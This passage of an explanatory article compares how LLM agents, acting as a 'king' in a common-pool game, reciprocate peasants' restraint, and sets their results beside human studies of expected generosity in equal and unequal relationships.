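A high equality score is weak evidence of reciprocity. In the king version, GPT-4o scored 0.96 and o4-mini scored 0.93, but GPT-4o's groups sustained the pool for all 12 rounds, while o4-mini's destroyed it in the first or second. The o4-mini agents earned similarly small amounts, mainly because the peasants had taken nearly all they could before the king moved.

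The king's choice in the first round is more informative. Borah compares the models with 19 human kings, who took an average of $18.16. GPT-4o kings took $17.40 and GPT-4o-mini kings took $72.60.

Knowing how much the peasants held back helps in judging these amounts. Borah describes averages of $13.41 for people and $15.20 for GPT-4o-mini as the money in the pool when the king moves. That can't be right, because three peasants who take at most $30 each always leave at least $30. The figures make sense if they are the average amount each peasant left of the $30 they could have taken. The human kings would then have had about $70 in the pool and taken 26 percent of it, while the GPT-4o-mini kings would have had about $76 and taken 96 percent. The 96 percent matches the extraction rate that Borah reports separately.

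On that reading, the GPT-4o-mini peasants held back about as much as the human ones, and their king took almost all of what they left. This is fairly strong evidence against positive reciprocity in the king's role. A king that leaves only 4 percent after the peasants show restraint can't leave much less after they are greedy, so their restraint must have almost no effect on how much it leaves.

GPT-4o's restraint is harder to interpret, because a selfish king also has reason to leave money in the pool, where it will double. In a game that lasted all 12 rounds, the GPT-4o king took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last, when there was no future pool to protect. A control like the one for the trust game, in which a random draw leaves the same amount in the pool, would show whether the king was repaying the peasants.

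### Whose turn it is when one person is the boss

The words "king" and "peasant" might lead a model to play the king as someone who owes nothing in return. Borah tested this by renaming the players Agent A and Agent D, and the results hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini still took 98 percent of what was left to it, and GPT-4o took 30 percent. For these two models, the king's powers seem to affect the results much more than the title does.

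People seem to apply a different standard when one person outranks the other. *Expectations of Reciprocal Generosity Are Specific to Equal Relationships* (Chen and Saxe, 2026) examines this in six online experiments with 599 adults in the United States.

In one experiment, 59 people read about 18 everyday situations in which one person was generous to another, for example by buying the coffee at a work meeting. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much the two characters would expect the recipient to do the same next time, and how much they would expect the generous person to do it again.

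| What readers knew about the relationship | Other person next time | Same person again |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.61 | 4.75 |
| Equal power, status or influence | 4.75 | 4.49 |
| Unequal power, status or influence | 3.48 | 5.25 |

When two people were equals, participants expected them to take turns being generous slightly more than they expected the same person to be generous again. When the two were unequal, participants expected the same person to be generous again, and by a much larger margin. In a second experiment, it didn't matter which of the two had the higher rank. The average rating for "same person again" was 4.87 when the higher-ranked person had been generous first and 4.86 when the lower-ranked person had.

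The cost of the generous act had almost no effect on these expectations, and the benefit had little effect. This doesn't fit a standard of equal costs or equal benefits very well, although the experiment measured expectations about who would be generous next, not judgments about how much they should give.

The evidence is mainly about what people expect, which may differ from what they do. But two of the six experiments tested people's own strategies in games played for money, and Chen and Saxe report that the description of the relationship had a strong effect in all six. The participants were all American adults recruited online, so the results may not hold in societies with other customs about rank.

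Saxe suggests to MIT News that people do the extra work of keeping track of turns when they want to keep a relationship equal. Following precedent is easier because everyone knows what to expect. An earlier study, *How taking turns communicates desired equality in social relationships*, found that people infer an equal relationship when they see two people taking turns, and expect others to return generosity to show that they want one.

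This kind of precedent can excuse a response gap of 0, which a different standard otherwise can't. If a manager always buys the coffee, both people may expect the employee never to pay in return. A language model trained on human writing could have learned the same custom, and would then appear not to reciprocate.

Unequal payoffs do not imply unequal rank, however. In Battle of the Sexes, neither player is the other's boss, and trust-game prompts usually describe two strangers. The precedent explanation is plausible only when the prompt suggests a hierarchy, as the words "boss" and "worker" do. An experimenter can test it by keeping the payoffs the same and describing the players as equal colleagues in one version and as manager and employee in another. If the model returns favours only between colleagues, it fails to return a manager's favours because of the relationship, not because it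 lacks reciprocity in general.
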